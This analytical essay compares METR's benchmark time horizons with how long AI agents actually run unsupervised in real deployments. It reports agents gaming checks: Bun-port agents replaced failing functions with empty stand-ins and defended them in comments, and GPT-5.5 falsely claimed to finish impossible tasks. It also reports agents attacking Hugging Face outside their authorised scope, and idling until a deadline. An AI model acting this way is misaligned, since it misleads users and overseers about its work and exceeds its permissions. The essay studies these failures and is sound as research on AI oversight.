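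There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. Both projects have stricter standards than most software. METR's reviewers were not the maintainers, and their time estimates were rough. The harness was basic, and METR thought a better one, or instructions written for each project, might improve the results a lot. The model is also now old.

The problem has probably outlasted it, since recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 produced the evaluation designs that METR's researchers found unusable in November 2026. Human judgement isn't always the stricter standard, though. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code sessions, the standard that a machine could check was stricter.

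Training may widen the difference. Developers improve models partly by rewarding answers that a program can verify, and METR suggested that models may therefore get better at checkable work than at other work. Automatically marked tests would then overstate models' general ability, and the overstatement would grow as such training continued. However, METR's agent made decent, if incomplete, progress on documentation and code quality. Those skills may be improving at a similar pace with a delay, in which case the gap is a matter of months and not permanent.

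### Missing information

Soon after METR published its first time horizons, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails if AI systems could do most hour-long tasks. Few emails take an hour to write, and a language model can produce a reasonable one in seconds.

He answered that a horizon measured on software doesn't carry over to other work. A similar calculation for chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, yet they couldn't have run an office. He added that many jobs need success rates of 95% or more, at which the horizon is much shorter, and that real tasks involve information the agent doesn't have.

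Ho looked at what an AI would need to know to answer emails he had received. For one about a possible job, it would need to know whether he was interested and when he was free. To follow up on a project, it would need to know what he and the sender had discussed. Other people wanted advice that depended on what it is like to work at Epoch AI. Giving an AI access to his calendar would be easy, but supplying the rest might mean recording people's conversations all day, which would create privacy and security problems. He also doubted that a long job could be automated by splitting it into very short ones, because each piece would depend on knowledge held in the others.

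METR's tasks are self-contained by design, so agents don't need context from outside the task. Coding agents at OpenAI have only some of the context for their work. They can read the code, but they may not have access to a lunch discussion in which two researchers decided what an experiment was for.

Ho explains why agents stop early, but it is less clear that this makes the tests wrong. A skilled newcomer without this information would fail too. If an agent could do the job once told what it needed to know, it has an ability the deployer hasn't yet used, which is close to what Anthropic means by an overhang. Ho's argument counts against the tests only where no practical amount of explanation would be enough, or where writing the explanation takes as long as doing the work.

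Ho considered whether people simply underuse AI, but doubted that this was the main cause. In a 2025 survey he cites, 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said the tools were "not helpful, required or used for their work", while 14% didn't understand how to use them and 12% didn't trust them. He is right to call this weak evidence, because "not required or used" could describe an employer who has never tried the tools. He also mentions an online quiz on which tasks GPT-4 could do, where the median participant did worse than someone who answered "50%" to every question. If users are that bad at predicting what a model can do, they may be giving it some tasks it can't do and withholding others it can.

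### Two rejected papers

The clearest failures come from research with no fixed answer. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes "shadow evaluations" that a team led from Princeton University published in mid-2026. The team found the researchers behind two AI papers that had not yet appeared anywhere, so no agent could have learned the results in training or looked them up. The researchers wrote down each paper's main questions, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing to produce a paper on each set. The researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both without hesitation.

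The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults the experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text. Both stopped with hours left and less than half the model budget spent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it all. They also ignored the limit on the paper's length.

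Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same question and may have preferred their own approach. The team acknowledges its reputation for doubting claims of imminent superintelligence, and it recruited collaborators who don't share those doubts. Those collaborators still differ over whether the agents lacked creativity or had committed too early to one idea and couldn't use the feedback. A better harness might have helped with budgeting and backtracking, and the team intends to test that.

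The rejections alone don't contradict METR's horizons. The original work took experts months. If three months is 500 hours, METR's formula gives even an agent with a 40-hour horizon only about a 10% chance of success, so two failures are likely. But the way the agents failed does count against the tests. They gave up on ideas too soon and added caveats instead of fixing weaknesses, which can ruin an afternoon's investigation as well as a three-month project. METR's usual tasks rarely reveal these errors, because an agent knows what it is aiming for when a task has a pass mark.

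### Why the real-work figures may be too low

Several objections to this case concern the tasks people hand over. People may delegate jobs they can't easily do themselves, such as a bug they have already failed to fix. A job like that might look like three hours' work but be much harder than the typical three-hour task.

Users do seem to be growing more ambitious. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex records, found a nearly tenfold rise since the start of the year in the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. OpenAI's September report likewise describes a move towards longer and higher-level work.

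But a shift towards longer tasks can't by itself explain low success among tasks of similar length. The delegated three-hour tasks would have to be harder than other three-hour tasks, and there is little evidence either way. OpenAI's staff said that agents are particularly good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and one team stopped holding help sessions because attendance had fallen. In those cases, agents did well at jobs that researchers were stuck on. Researchers also have an obvious motive to delegate chores, which would raise the success rate.

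A stronger objection is that METR's instructions are clear, whereas a researcher may type one line and expect the agent to work out the rest. A good agent would ask what the researcher meant. If the classifier counts the researcher's answer as an intervention, the agent's success is recorded as assisted, and an agent that guesses correctly scores better than one that asks.

Someone forecasting what models can do should discount failures caused by bad instructions, as Naam did, but a manager deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight should count them, because future instructions will be just as vague.

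The most quantitative objection is that the two sides may be counting different people's hours. METR times competent outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to make changes to METR's own code. If OpenAI's "two to four hours" is the time needed by a researcher who already knows the system, METR would count the same task as far longer. The 2 hours 13 minutes derived above would become 11 to 40 hours, which is the range between METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and its reported working week. The real-work record and the tests would then roughly agree at 50% success.

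They would agree less well at 80%. Sixteen minutes would become somewhere between 1 hour 22 minutes and just under five hours. The top of that range is longer than the four hours METR measured for Mythos Preview, but well short of the nearly nine hours that Naam's rule predicts. Naam knows of this difference and puts it at up to tenfold, which he considers too small to explain his ratios. A tenfold correction would leave gaps of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google, much smaller than his headline figures.

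The correction may not apply. The ratio of 5 to 18 comes from a handful of code changes at one organisation. In September, OpenAI defined its measure as "the estimated time a human would take to complete the task", and that human could be the researcher who asked or a capable stranger. If it is the stranger, no correction is needed, and OpenAI's agents fall short of the benchmark by a factor of about 18 at 50% success.

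## The case that some agents already run further than their reliability warrants

In October 2026 OpenAI's researchers were running more agents than ever, even though the agents often failed or needed help. On the third reading of the gap, this is a warning sign. Most turns last under a minute, but a small group of users leaves agents working for a day or more, or runs many at once, on jobs far larger than any that agents have reliably completed in tests. These users already give agents more autonomy than the agents' reliability warrants.

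### What the record runs involved

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* announced that GPT-5-Codex had worked independently for more than seven hours at a time on large coding tasks. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* later described a run of about 25 hours in which a newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex, built a design tool from a written specification. In Claude Code, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes, and the 25-hour run was about 35 times that long.

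Other companies have reported projects lasting weeks. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026), a post from the code-editor company Cursor, describes hundreds of agents building a web browser from scratch. In May 2026 Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust, as he explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so all these accounts come from companies that sell coding agents.

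| Run | Length | Human involvement | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex, large coding tasks | One agent, over 7 hours | None during the run, by OpenAI's account | The agent, by running tests |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, design tool | One agent, about 25 hours | None during the run | The person who set the task judged it good |
| Cursor, web browser | Hundreds of agents, close to a week | No count published | A "judge" agent after each cycle |
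| Cursor, moving its own code to a new framework | Over three weeks | No count published | Automated tests, with human review still to come |
| Bun, Zig to Rust | Up to 64 agents, 11 days | One engineer monitored most days and edited the agents' instructions | Two Claude reviewers per change, the full test suite, then the engineer |

Only OpenAI's two runs had one agent working continuously. In Cursor's system, planner agents wrote tasks, worker agents each finished one and handed in the code, and a judge agent decided whether to start another cycle with fresh agents. Cursor needed the fresh starts because agents drifted from the goal, and Lin says some agents still run "for far too long". An earlier version, in which all agents had equal status and claimed tasks from a shared file, did worse. Twenty agents got through as much work as two or three, and they avoided the difficult tasks.

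Sumner used about 50 workflows over the 11 days, running at most four at once. In a typical one, a Claude agent translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the code change but none of the reasoning behind it. The length of a project like this depends mostly on the harness, so it is weak evidence of how long one model can stay on course.

A long time horizon doesn't guarantee that a model can stay on task either. Lin found that Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the five-hour horizon, tended to stop early and take shortcuts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed on task for longer.

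These projects are also much larger than the tasks that METR found agents complete half the time. AIGazine reports that METR put GPT-5.3-Codex's 50% horizon at roughly 6.5 hours. If the design tool would take a person a month, METR's formula with a typical slope gives the agent about a 6% chance of finishing it. Sumner thinks the Bun translation would have taken three engineers a year, or about 6,000 hours. Even an agent with a 40-hour horizon would have had about a 1% chance of finishing it by the same formula.

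One reason the published runs succeeded anyway is that companies choose which runs to write about. One published success in twenty attempts would fit a 6% success rate well. A record run shows that an agent can succeed, but a user deciding whether to leave one alone overnight needs to know how often it does.

The other reason applies to Bun, where most of the job was divisible. Agents could translate each of 1,448 files by following the same written guide, so METR wouldn't count the job as a single 6,000-hour task. The parts that depended on one another took longer. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the Rust code in about two days. None of it worked yet, and most of the remaining time went on making it compile and pass its tests.

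Sumner's supervision mattered during that stage. He had told the agents to get every part to compile, and some did it by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to defend these workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. The test suite would probably have exposed the missing functions eventually, but by then other agents might have built on the stand-ins.

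### Many agents at once

Measures of turn length miss the autonomy agents gain when one person runs several at once. If a researcher runs four agents and each works for 30 minutes before asking something, the log shows the same 30-minute turns as it would for one agent, but each agent gets about a quarter of the attention.

OpenAI's agent-workday measure does capture this, because it adds up all agents' run time in eight-hour units. In October 2026 the company's researchers averaged 5.7 agent-workdays each per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). That is nearly 46 hours of agent work a day. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at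 once at their daily peak, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

The total includes subagents, so it doesn't mean that any one agent did several days of research in a day, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out about an earlier figure.

Still, nobody can follow that much work closely. At 5.7 agent-workdays a day, a researcher's agents run for about 319 hours a week. Someone who spent a 40-hour week only watching them would have seven and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. Some of those hours need little attention, since an agent that monitors a training run presumably spends much of its time waiting. But researchers also have other work, so they must spend less time than that on supervision.

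Heavy use of this kind extends beyond the research staff. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the company's employees at the 99th percentile of use regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent turns a day. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, which discusses that project, warns that agent swarms may be prone to groupthink. If so, adding more agents to check one another's work would help less than one might expect from their number.

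### Whether delegation has outrun reliability

Critics point first to the size of the jobs people give agents. By May 2026, 70% of Codex users had made a request that OpenAI estimated at more than an hour of human work. In March, OpenAI's agents had finished only 23% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help. The comparison is rough because outside users give agents different work. Virtualization Review (2026) also notes that a model estimated the durations and that OpenAI calls the thresholds directional. Still, people delegate tasks that agents often can't finish alone.

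Running agents in parallel makes the problem worse. Many of the successes OpenAI recorded on longer tasks depended on somebody noticing that the agent needed help. A researcher supervising 16 agents will notice less often. Success rates recorded when people had time to steer may therefore overstate how well the same agents do when they share a supervisor.

Errors also accumulate over a long run. Suppose a job has 25 stages, each of which depends on the one before, and an agent gets each stage right 95% of the time. If nothing catches the mistakes, it gets the whole job right only 28% of the time.

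Users also can't safely rely on an agent to report its own failures. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) cites an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts. Most real tasks are possible, and companies report much less cheating in ordinary use. But the longer an agent runs unattended, the more likely it is to meet an impossible step, and a user who returns in the morning may have only the agent's own report that everything went well.

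According to the same 80,000 Hours account, METR found that agents are strong where progress is easy to measure and make serious errors of judgement elsewhere. Infobae reported that the OpenAI researchers who complained of "AI slop" also said such work needs close review before anyone builds on it at scale. Agents also acted outside their authorised scope several times in 2026. OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI failed to disclose another case, according to Fortune (2026).

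Those incidents are weaker evidence for this reading than they first appear, because an agent can exceed its permissions in ten minutes, or stay within them for a week and still get the work wrong. They are a good reason to limit what agents can reach, but a deployer can't use them to judge how long a run is too long.

### Tests, reversibility and monitoring

Defenders of long runs reply that most such runs are software projects, where mistakes are easy to find and undo. Johnston and colleagues call software a domain where AI outputs are "comparatively easy to verify", and under 1% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of API calls appeared irreversible. METR also says that agents do best on measurable work, so people may have chosen the right jobs for long runs.

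Whether a long run is reckless depends a great deal on how well automatic tests catch the agent's mistakes. In the 25-stage job, suppose that a test follows each stage and catches 90% of the mistakes, and that the agent tries again whenever the test fails. If the retries succeed as often as the first attempts, the chance of getting everything right rises from 28% to 88%. If the tests catch only half of the mistakes, it rises to 52%.

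Bun had a very good test suite. It existed before the translation and was written in TypeScript, so it worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. On one platform it ran 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Before merging the new code, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped any. Because the merge wasn't a release, he could still have gone back to the Zig version.

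The Rust port seems to have held up. Sumner wrote that versions of Claude Code since 17 June use it and that "barely anyone noticed", and Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his own installation. But the tests didn't catch everything. After the merge, the team went through 11 rounds of security review, and a program that feeds random input to Bun's parsers led to about 15 further fixes. Some of the bugs fixed may have come from the Zig original.

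Cursor's browser shows what happens with a weaker check. In comments reposted in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Willison mentions a garbled tab name and a huge plus icon floating near the search box on Google's home page. A critic summarised in FeedBagel's *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents* objected that Cursor had implied success without enough evidence. The faults did no harm in an experiment, and a half-working browser after a week is still remarkable. But judge agents let the project continue through repeated cycles, and they cannot replace a test suite that defines what the program should do.

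The reply also rests on how people supervise agents. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often, and Sumner worked similarly. He read the agents' output, looked for recurring mistakes and changed the instructions that caused them, instead of correcting each line of code by hand. One such change can fix thousands of files, so an engineer who works this way can oversee far more than one who approves every command. Products also support this kind of supervision. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* says users can redirect the model while it works without it losing track of the task.

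Users also don't always trust the agents they run for a long time. If a failed run takes some computing and ten minutes of review, a user can sensibly start four and throw two away. In an OpenAI survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. They find the agents useful, but the agents could still often be wrong.

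This defence needs a quick and easy way to tell good results from bad, and research often doesn't have one. The two papers that agents wrote in the Princeton-led experiment looked finished, and it took experts in the subject to reject them. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents struggle with experiment planning, which no existing test suite can check. A person has to check it, and at OpenAI that person may have only a few minutes for each hour that an agent has worked.

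## Can hours of human work be compared with hours of agent running?

All three readings of the gap start from a horizon of nearly five hours and a turn of 42 minutes. The horizon measures human work and the turn measures an agent's running time, so the real size of the gap depends on how fast agents work compared with people. People often treat the two as measurements of the same quantity, which makes the horizon look about seven times as long as the turn.

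The field's vocabulary makes it easy to mistake METR's time horizon for the time an agent can work alone. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a review of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, aims in part to define terms that researchers use loosely. Yet it uses "autonomy time" as another name for METR's metric, which sounds like the time an agent spends working unsupervised. On its measurements page, METR's answer to whether a time horizon is the length of time agents can act autonomously begins with "No".

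### Three clocks

The comparison involves human task time, run time and turn length. A turn lasts as long as the whole run only if the agent finishes without a check-in.

Suppose a job would take a person five hours, and an agent finishes it in a single 40-minute turn, spending 30 minutes writing text and code and 10 minutes running tests. The table shows how changing one thing at a time affects the three clocks.

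| What changes | Human task time | Run time | Longest turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 h | 40 min | 40 min |
| The model writes 2.5 times as fast | 5 h | 22 min | 22 min |
| Three subagents split the writing equally | 5 h | 20 min | 20 min |
| The tests wait an hour for a free machine | 5 h | 100 min | 100 min |
| The agent asks one question halfway through | 5 h | 40 min | 20 min |
| The person knows the code and works five times as fast | 1 h | 40 min | 40 min |

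The faster model is a real product, Anthropic's Fast Mode, in which Claude Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as fast as usual. The fivefold difference between people is the low end of the range METR found when it compared contractors with the maintainers of its own code.

The agent does the same job in every row, but someone who judged autonomy by turn length would conclude that the users of the fast model and the subagents gave their agents about half as much freedom as before, and that the user with the busy test machine gave the most.

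Turn length also excludes time when the agent is stopped. If an agent asks a question at 11 p.m. and the developer answers at 8 a.m., the nine hours in between count toward neither turn, even though the developer gave no input during that time.

### Converting one into the other

To compare hours of human work with hours of agent running, we would need the speed ratio, which is the time a person takes to do a job divided by the time the agent takes. If an agent works *s* times as fast as a person, a turn of *d* minutes covers *s* × *d* minutes of human work. A 42-minute turn would therefore cover 4 hours and 49 minutes of human work if the agent were about 6.9 times as fast as a person (289 minutes ÷ 42 minutes).

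| Speed ratio | Human work in a 42-minute turn | Horizon divided by that work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 min | 6.9 |
| 3 | 2 h 6 min | 2.3 |
| 6.9 | 4 h 49 min | 1.0 |
| 10 | 7 h | 0.7 |
| 20 | 14 h | 0.3 |

If agents work three times as fast as people, the sevenfold gap shrinks to a little over twofold. If they work ten times as fast, the longest turns in Claude Code already contain more work than the tasks METR expects the model to complete half the time.

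The break-even ratio is uncertain. METR's confidence interval for the horizon, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, gives a ratio between 2.6 and 29. When METR moved to its larger task suite in January 2026, its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, which raises the ratio to 7.6. Using the model's 80% horizon of 27 minutes, the ratio is 0.64, so an agent working at human speed would already exceed that horizon in its longest turns.

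### What speed ratios researchers have found

METR is best placed to give the ratio of human to agent time because its agents and human testers attempt the same tasks, but it says only that agents are "typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully". Agents take fewer actions, often write code in one go, and need to look up less. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the set-up and the company running the model. If "several" means three to ten, a 42-minute turn covers roughly two to seven hours of human work, a range that includes the five-hour horizon.

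Outside software, the ratio of human time to agent time varies widely. *Buildrix* (2026) compares agents with engineers on eight building-engineering tasks, such as predicting how many people will occupy a building the next day. The engineers reported 8 to 160 working hours per task. An agent run took nine minutes on average, and 79% of runs succeeded. Agents are slower than people on small operations in a computer interface. In *ComponentBench* (2026), the fastest set-up took 3.7 times as long as a person and the slowest took 21.5 times as long.

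| Work | Speed ratio | Human work in a 42-minute turn |
|---|---|---|
| Building engineering (*Buildrix*) | 53 to 1,070 | 37 to 750 hours |
| Mostly software (METR) | "several", taken here as 3 to 10 | 2 to 7 hours |
| Small interface operations (*ComponentBench*) | 0.05 to 0.27 | 2 to 11 minutes |

The top row favors agents too much. The engineers reported their own hours, which may include working out what the task required, whereas the agents received a structured request. The calculation also compares the average run with the shortest and longest tasks, because the run times for individual tasks might differ. Even so, no single ratio could apply to all three kinds of work.

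Agents lose time on interface work because every click or keystroke needs another response from the model. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports on CowPilot, a tool that lets a person and an agent work on a web task together. On average, the agent worked for 93 seconds per standard task and the person for 24 seconds. Participants were neutral on whether they had finished sooner than they would have alone.

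The ratio between human and agent time also varies between models on identical software tasks. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a pilot in which agents rebuilt programs from a compiled copy and its documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 ran for 85 minutes on average and passed 65% of the tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran for 17.5 minutes and passed 60.5%. However long those tasks would take a person, an hour of GPT-5.5 running corresponded to almost five times as much human work as an hour of Opus 4.8. In a later pilot on the same kind of task, the faster model scored much lower. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran for a median of about 30 minutes and scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%.

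In the same pilots, Claude Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as the model would, and Sol estimated three times. At these rough ratios, a 42-minute turn would cover two to three hours of human work, about half the horizon. I wouldn't rely on these estimates, because Sol overestimated its own run time about threefold in the main *AgentTime* experiments. If its estimate of the professional's time was right, its actual ratio is closer to nine.

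The ratio can still be measured. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times agents that operate a computer, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same task set, and the average time per task was 89.5 seconds, give or take 2.2. Run time is quite repeatable when the model, harness and tasks stay fixed. METR could publish a ratio for each agent it tests, along with the set-up.

### Long runs that fail

METR's "several times faster" refers to tasks that agents complete. Turn logs also include failures, which can take longer. *BIABench* (2026) tested six agents on image analysis in biology. Runs that scored below 0.1 out of 1 lasted a median of 21 minutes, against 10 minutes for runs that scored at least 0.5. Converting agent time to human time at the rate for successful runs would count a typical failed run as about twice as much human work as a typical successful one.

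Within a single task, longer runs scored neither better nor worse, so the difference comes mostly from the tasks. Hard ones take longer and fail more often. That fits *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, in which agents used more steps on tasks that take people longer. Agents took 301 to 450 steps on just under 19% of the tasks that are easy for people and on 43% of the hard ones. Run length indicates something about the size of a job, but one would also expect to find stuck agents among the longest 0.1% of turns.

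### Matching units with different statistics

If the speed ratio were exactly 6.9, the 42-minute turn and the five-hour horizon would be equal in human hours, but this would mean little. The horizon is a midpoint over tasks that METR chose, while 42 minutes is an extreme percentile of everything people asked Claude Code to do, whether or not it worked. Latent Space pointed out this difference in its commentary on Anthropic's study but still found the two trends similar in direction.

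No principle determines which percentile of use should be compared with a 50% success rate. At the same ratio, the median turn of 45 seconds converts to about five minutes of human work, one fifty-sixth of the horizon. A critic of the tests could therefore choose a percentile that supports their view, as could someone who believes agents have unused capability.

Turns aren't whole tasks either. In the earlier login example, the longest turn took 14 minutes, which at a ratio of 6.9 equals about an hour and a half of human work. The whole job took 29 minutes, which equals 3 hours 20 minutes. The longest turn is the closer match to METR's tests, where agents finish a task with no help, but the user got the whole job done.

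### Whether agents can control how long they run

Turn length would be a better measure of autonomy if agents worked for as long as a job needed and then stopped. In *AgentTime* (October 2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents can instead work for a length of time that the user chooses. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, covering coding, computer use, question answering and automated research, removed the original time limits, and added an instruction to work on each task for the whole of a stated period.

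Each agent attempted every task three times, starting afresh, and was asked to work for a different length of time in each run. The longest time was typically 16 times the shortest, so that an agent might have too little time in one run and too much in another. The requested times ranged from one minute to 60 hours. A timer outside the agent's environment recorded the actual run time, and nothing forced the agent to continue if it stopped early.

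| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in run time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.9-fold | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.8-fold | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.2-fold | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It usually ran past the shortest time requested and stopped before the longest. In one run with the Codex harness, it was given 75 seconds for a chemistry question, thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. The requested time had much more effect on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimisation problem, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes. Swapping the harnesses changed these patterns only a little, so the difference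 lies mainly in the models.

Astra kept time much better, but it did not always use the time for work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 Astra runs that ended on time, excluding simple question-answering tasks. In 11, the agent was still changing the result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was re-checking earlier work, which may be useful. In the other 14, it had apparently finished and slept until the time was up. Of all the Astra runs they could classify, 9% slept. Asking for more time seldom improved the score.

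When the agents weren't asked to work for a set period, they predicted their run times poorly. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, but the median run lasted 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. After a run, they could estimate its length well, but only by reading timestamps and other clues in their own transcripts. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed those clues, Sol's estimates went from typically being off by 7% to being off by a factor of more than five. An analyst therefore can't recover a missing run time by asking the agent.

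These results make a long run weak evidence that the task needed that much time, at least when the user asked for a long run. A user who tells Astra to spend eight hours on a task may well get an eight-hour turn, and the log alone won't show whether two hours would have been enough. This is probably less of a problem for Anthropic's 42-minute figure, because few Claude Code prompts are likely to set a duration and the Claude model in the test largely ignored requested durations on closed tasks. But the longest runs tend to be open-ended projects, where Fable did stretch its work.

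*AgentTime* provides little evidence about runs that last a day or more. Only four of its tasks included requested periods longer than 8.3 hours, and each agent ran each task once per requested period, with one wording of the instruction. It also covers only three agents from two companies.

### Which comparisons survive

Anthropic warns that the horizon and its own turn lengths "are not directly comparable", and METR's list of cautions makes the same distinction. According to METR, the horizon is the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace at a 50% success rate. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 critique, describes the benchmark as a ranking of tasks by difficulty, measured in human time. A stricter critic might say that no conversion can work, because if hours are only a way of ordering tasks, dividing them by an agent's minutes gives nothing useful.

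Hours of human work can be compared with hours of agent running because both are durations. METR measured or estimated how long its tasks take humans, and the ratio between that time and an agent's run time on the same task is meaningful even if difficulty doesn't rise evenly with human time. Fithian found that it doesn't for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. A comparison needs a stated speed ratio for the same model and the same kind of work, but some claims hold over such a wide range of ratios that the exact value doesn't matter.

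METR put the horizon of the model used in the 25-hour Codex run at roughly 6.5 hours, so the run exceeded it unless the agent worked at about a quarter of human speed or slower, or spent most of the time waiting. The run looks even longer when converted to human hours, which strengthens the case that some users have gone beyond what the tests support. A 45-second turn, by contrast, would match the five-hour horizon only if the agent worked 385 times as fast as a human. Typical turns are therefore much smaller than the jobs the model can do in tests, although many people ask only for small things.

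The 42-minute turn falls between these extremes, where the answer depends on the ratio of human working time to agent running time. Nobody has published that ratio for Claude Code, so the turn can't show that deployers hold agents back or that the tests exaggerate. Anthropic's argument from the steady growth of its longest turns doesn't need the ratio, but faster models and more subagents would still distort the trend. OpenAI's success rates for its researchers' tasks avoid the problem altogether, because OpenAI estimated the size of each job in human hours. Anthropic could estimate the jobs behind its longest turns the same way.

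## What success rate delegation requires

METR's headline horizon uses a 50% success rate because that is the easiest level to estimate. Deployers seldom say what rate they need. When METR charted Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on only 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. He added that a model could nearly exhaust METR's tasks at 50% and still have plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%. A 50% success rate is far too low for some jobs, but for others an agent that fails three times in four is worth using.

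### How the horizon shrinks as the bar rises

The simplest account of failure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Doubling the length of the task then squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. With *h* as the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length *t*, and the longest task at a required rate *p*, are

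$$p = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad t_p = h \log_2(1/p)$$

At 80%, the second formula gives 0.32*h*. A rate like this would arise if a long task were a chain of steps and failing any one step ended the attempt.

Ord later dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, *k*, sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, rises if *k* is higher and falls if it is lower. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord reports that *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. It was about 0.37 for people, so their success rate falls more slowly than the models' on very long tasks.

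The table applies these two curves and METR's logistic curve to an agent with a 40-hour horizon, about what METR reportedly found for the newest models.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, slope 0.6 | Falling failure rate, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 h | 40 h | 40 h |
| 80% | 13 h | 8 h | 6 h |
| 90% | 6 h | 3 h 10 min | 1 h 45 min |
| 95% | 3 h | 1 h 20 min | 31 min |
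| 99% | 35 min | 12 min | 2 min |

At 80% success, the horizons from the three curves differ by a factor of two, and at 99% by a factor of 17. Ord found that in Hamilton's fits, the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve did, and the data don't show which is right. Someone who needs 99% reliability therefore can't estimate the 99% horizon from a published 50% horizon, even to within an order of magnitude.

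### What the measured ratios say about how agents fail

If a model failed at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. METR's estimates of the 80% horizon for individual models are all lower than that. The GPT-5 and o3 figures below come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread that relays METR's results.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
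| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 25% |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 4 h | 25% or less |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. On METR's curve, models improved mostly on longer tasks in 2025 and kept failing a fair share of short ones. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of four hours suggests that this changed in 2026, although both its 50% and 80% horizons are near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

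Low ratios can result from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, so they don't show that agents fail early or not at all. Ord draws that conclusion in his second article. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate during each task, with a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the others. Over all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours 14 minutes and its 80% horizon about 41 minutes. The ratio is 21%, even though the failure rate never falls during a task. Zhao (2026) proves more generally, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that whenever the ratio is below a quarter, METR's curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

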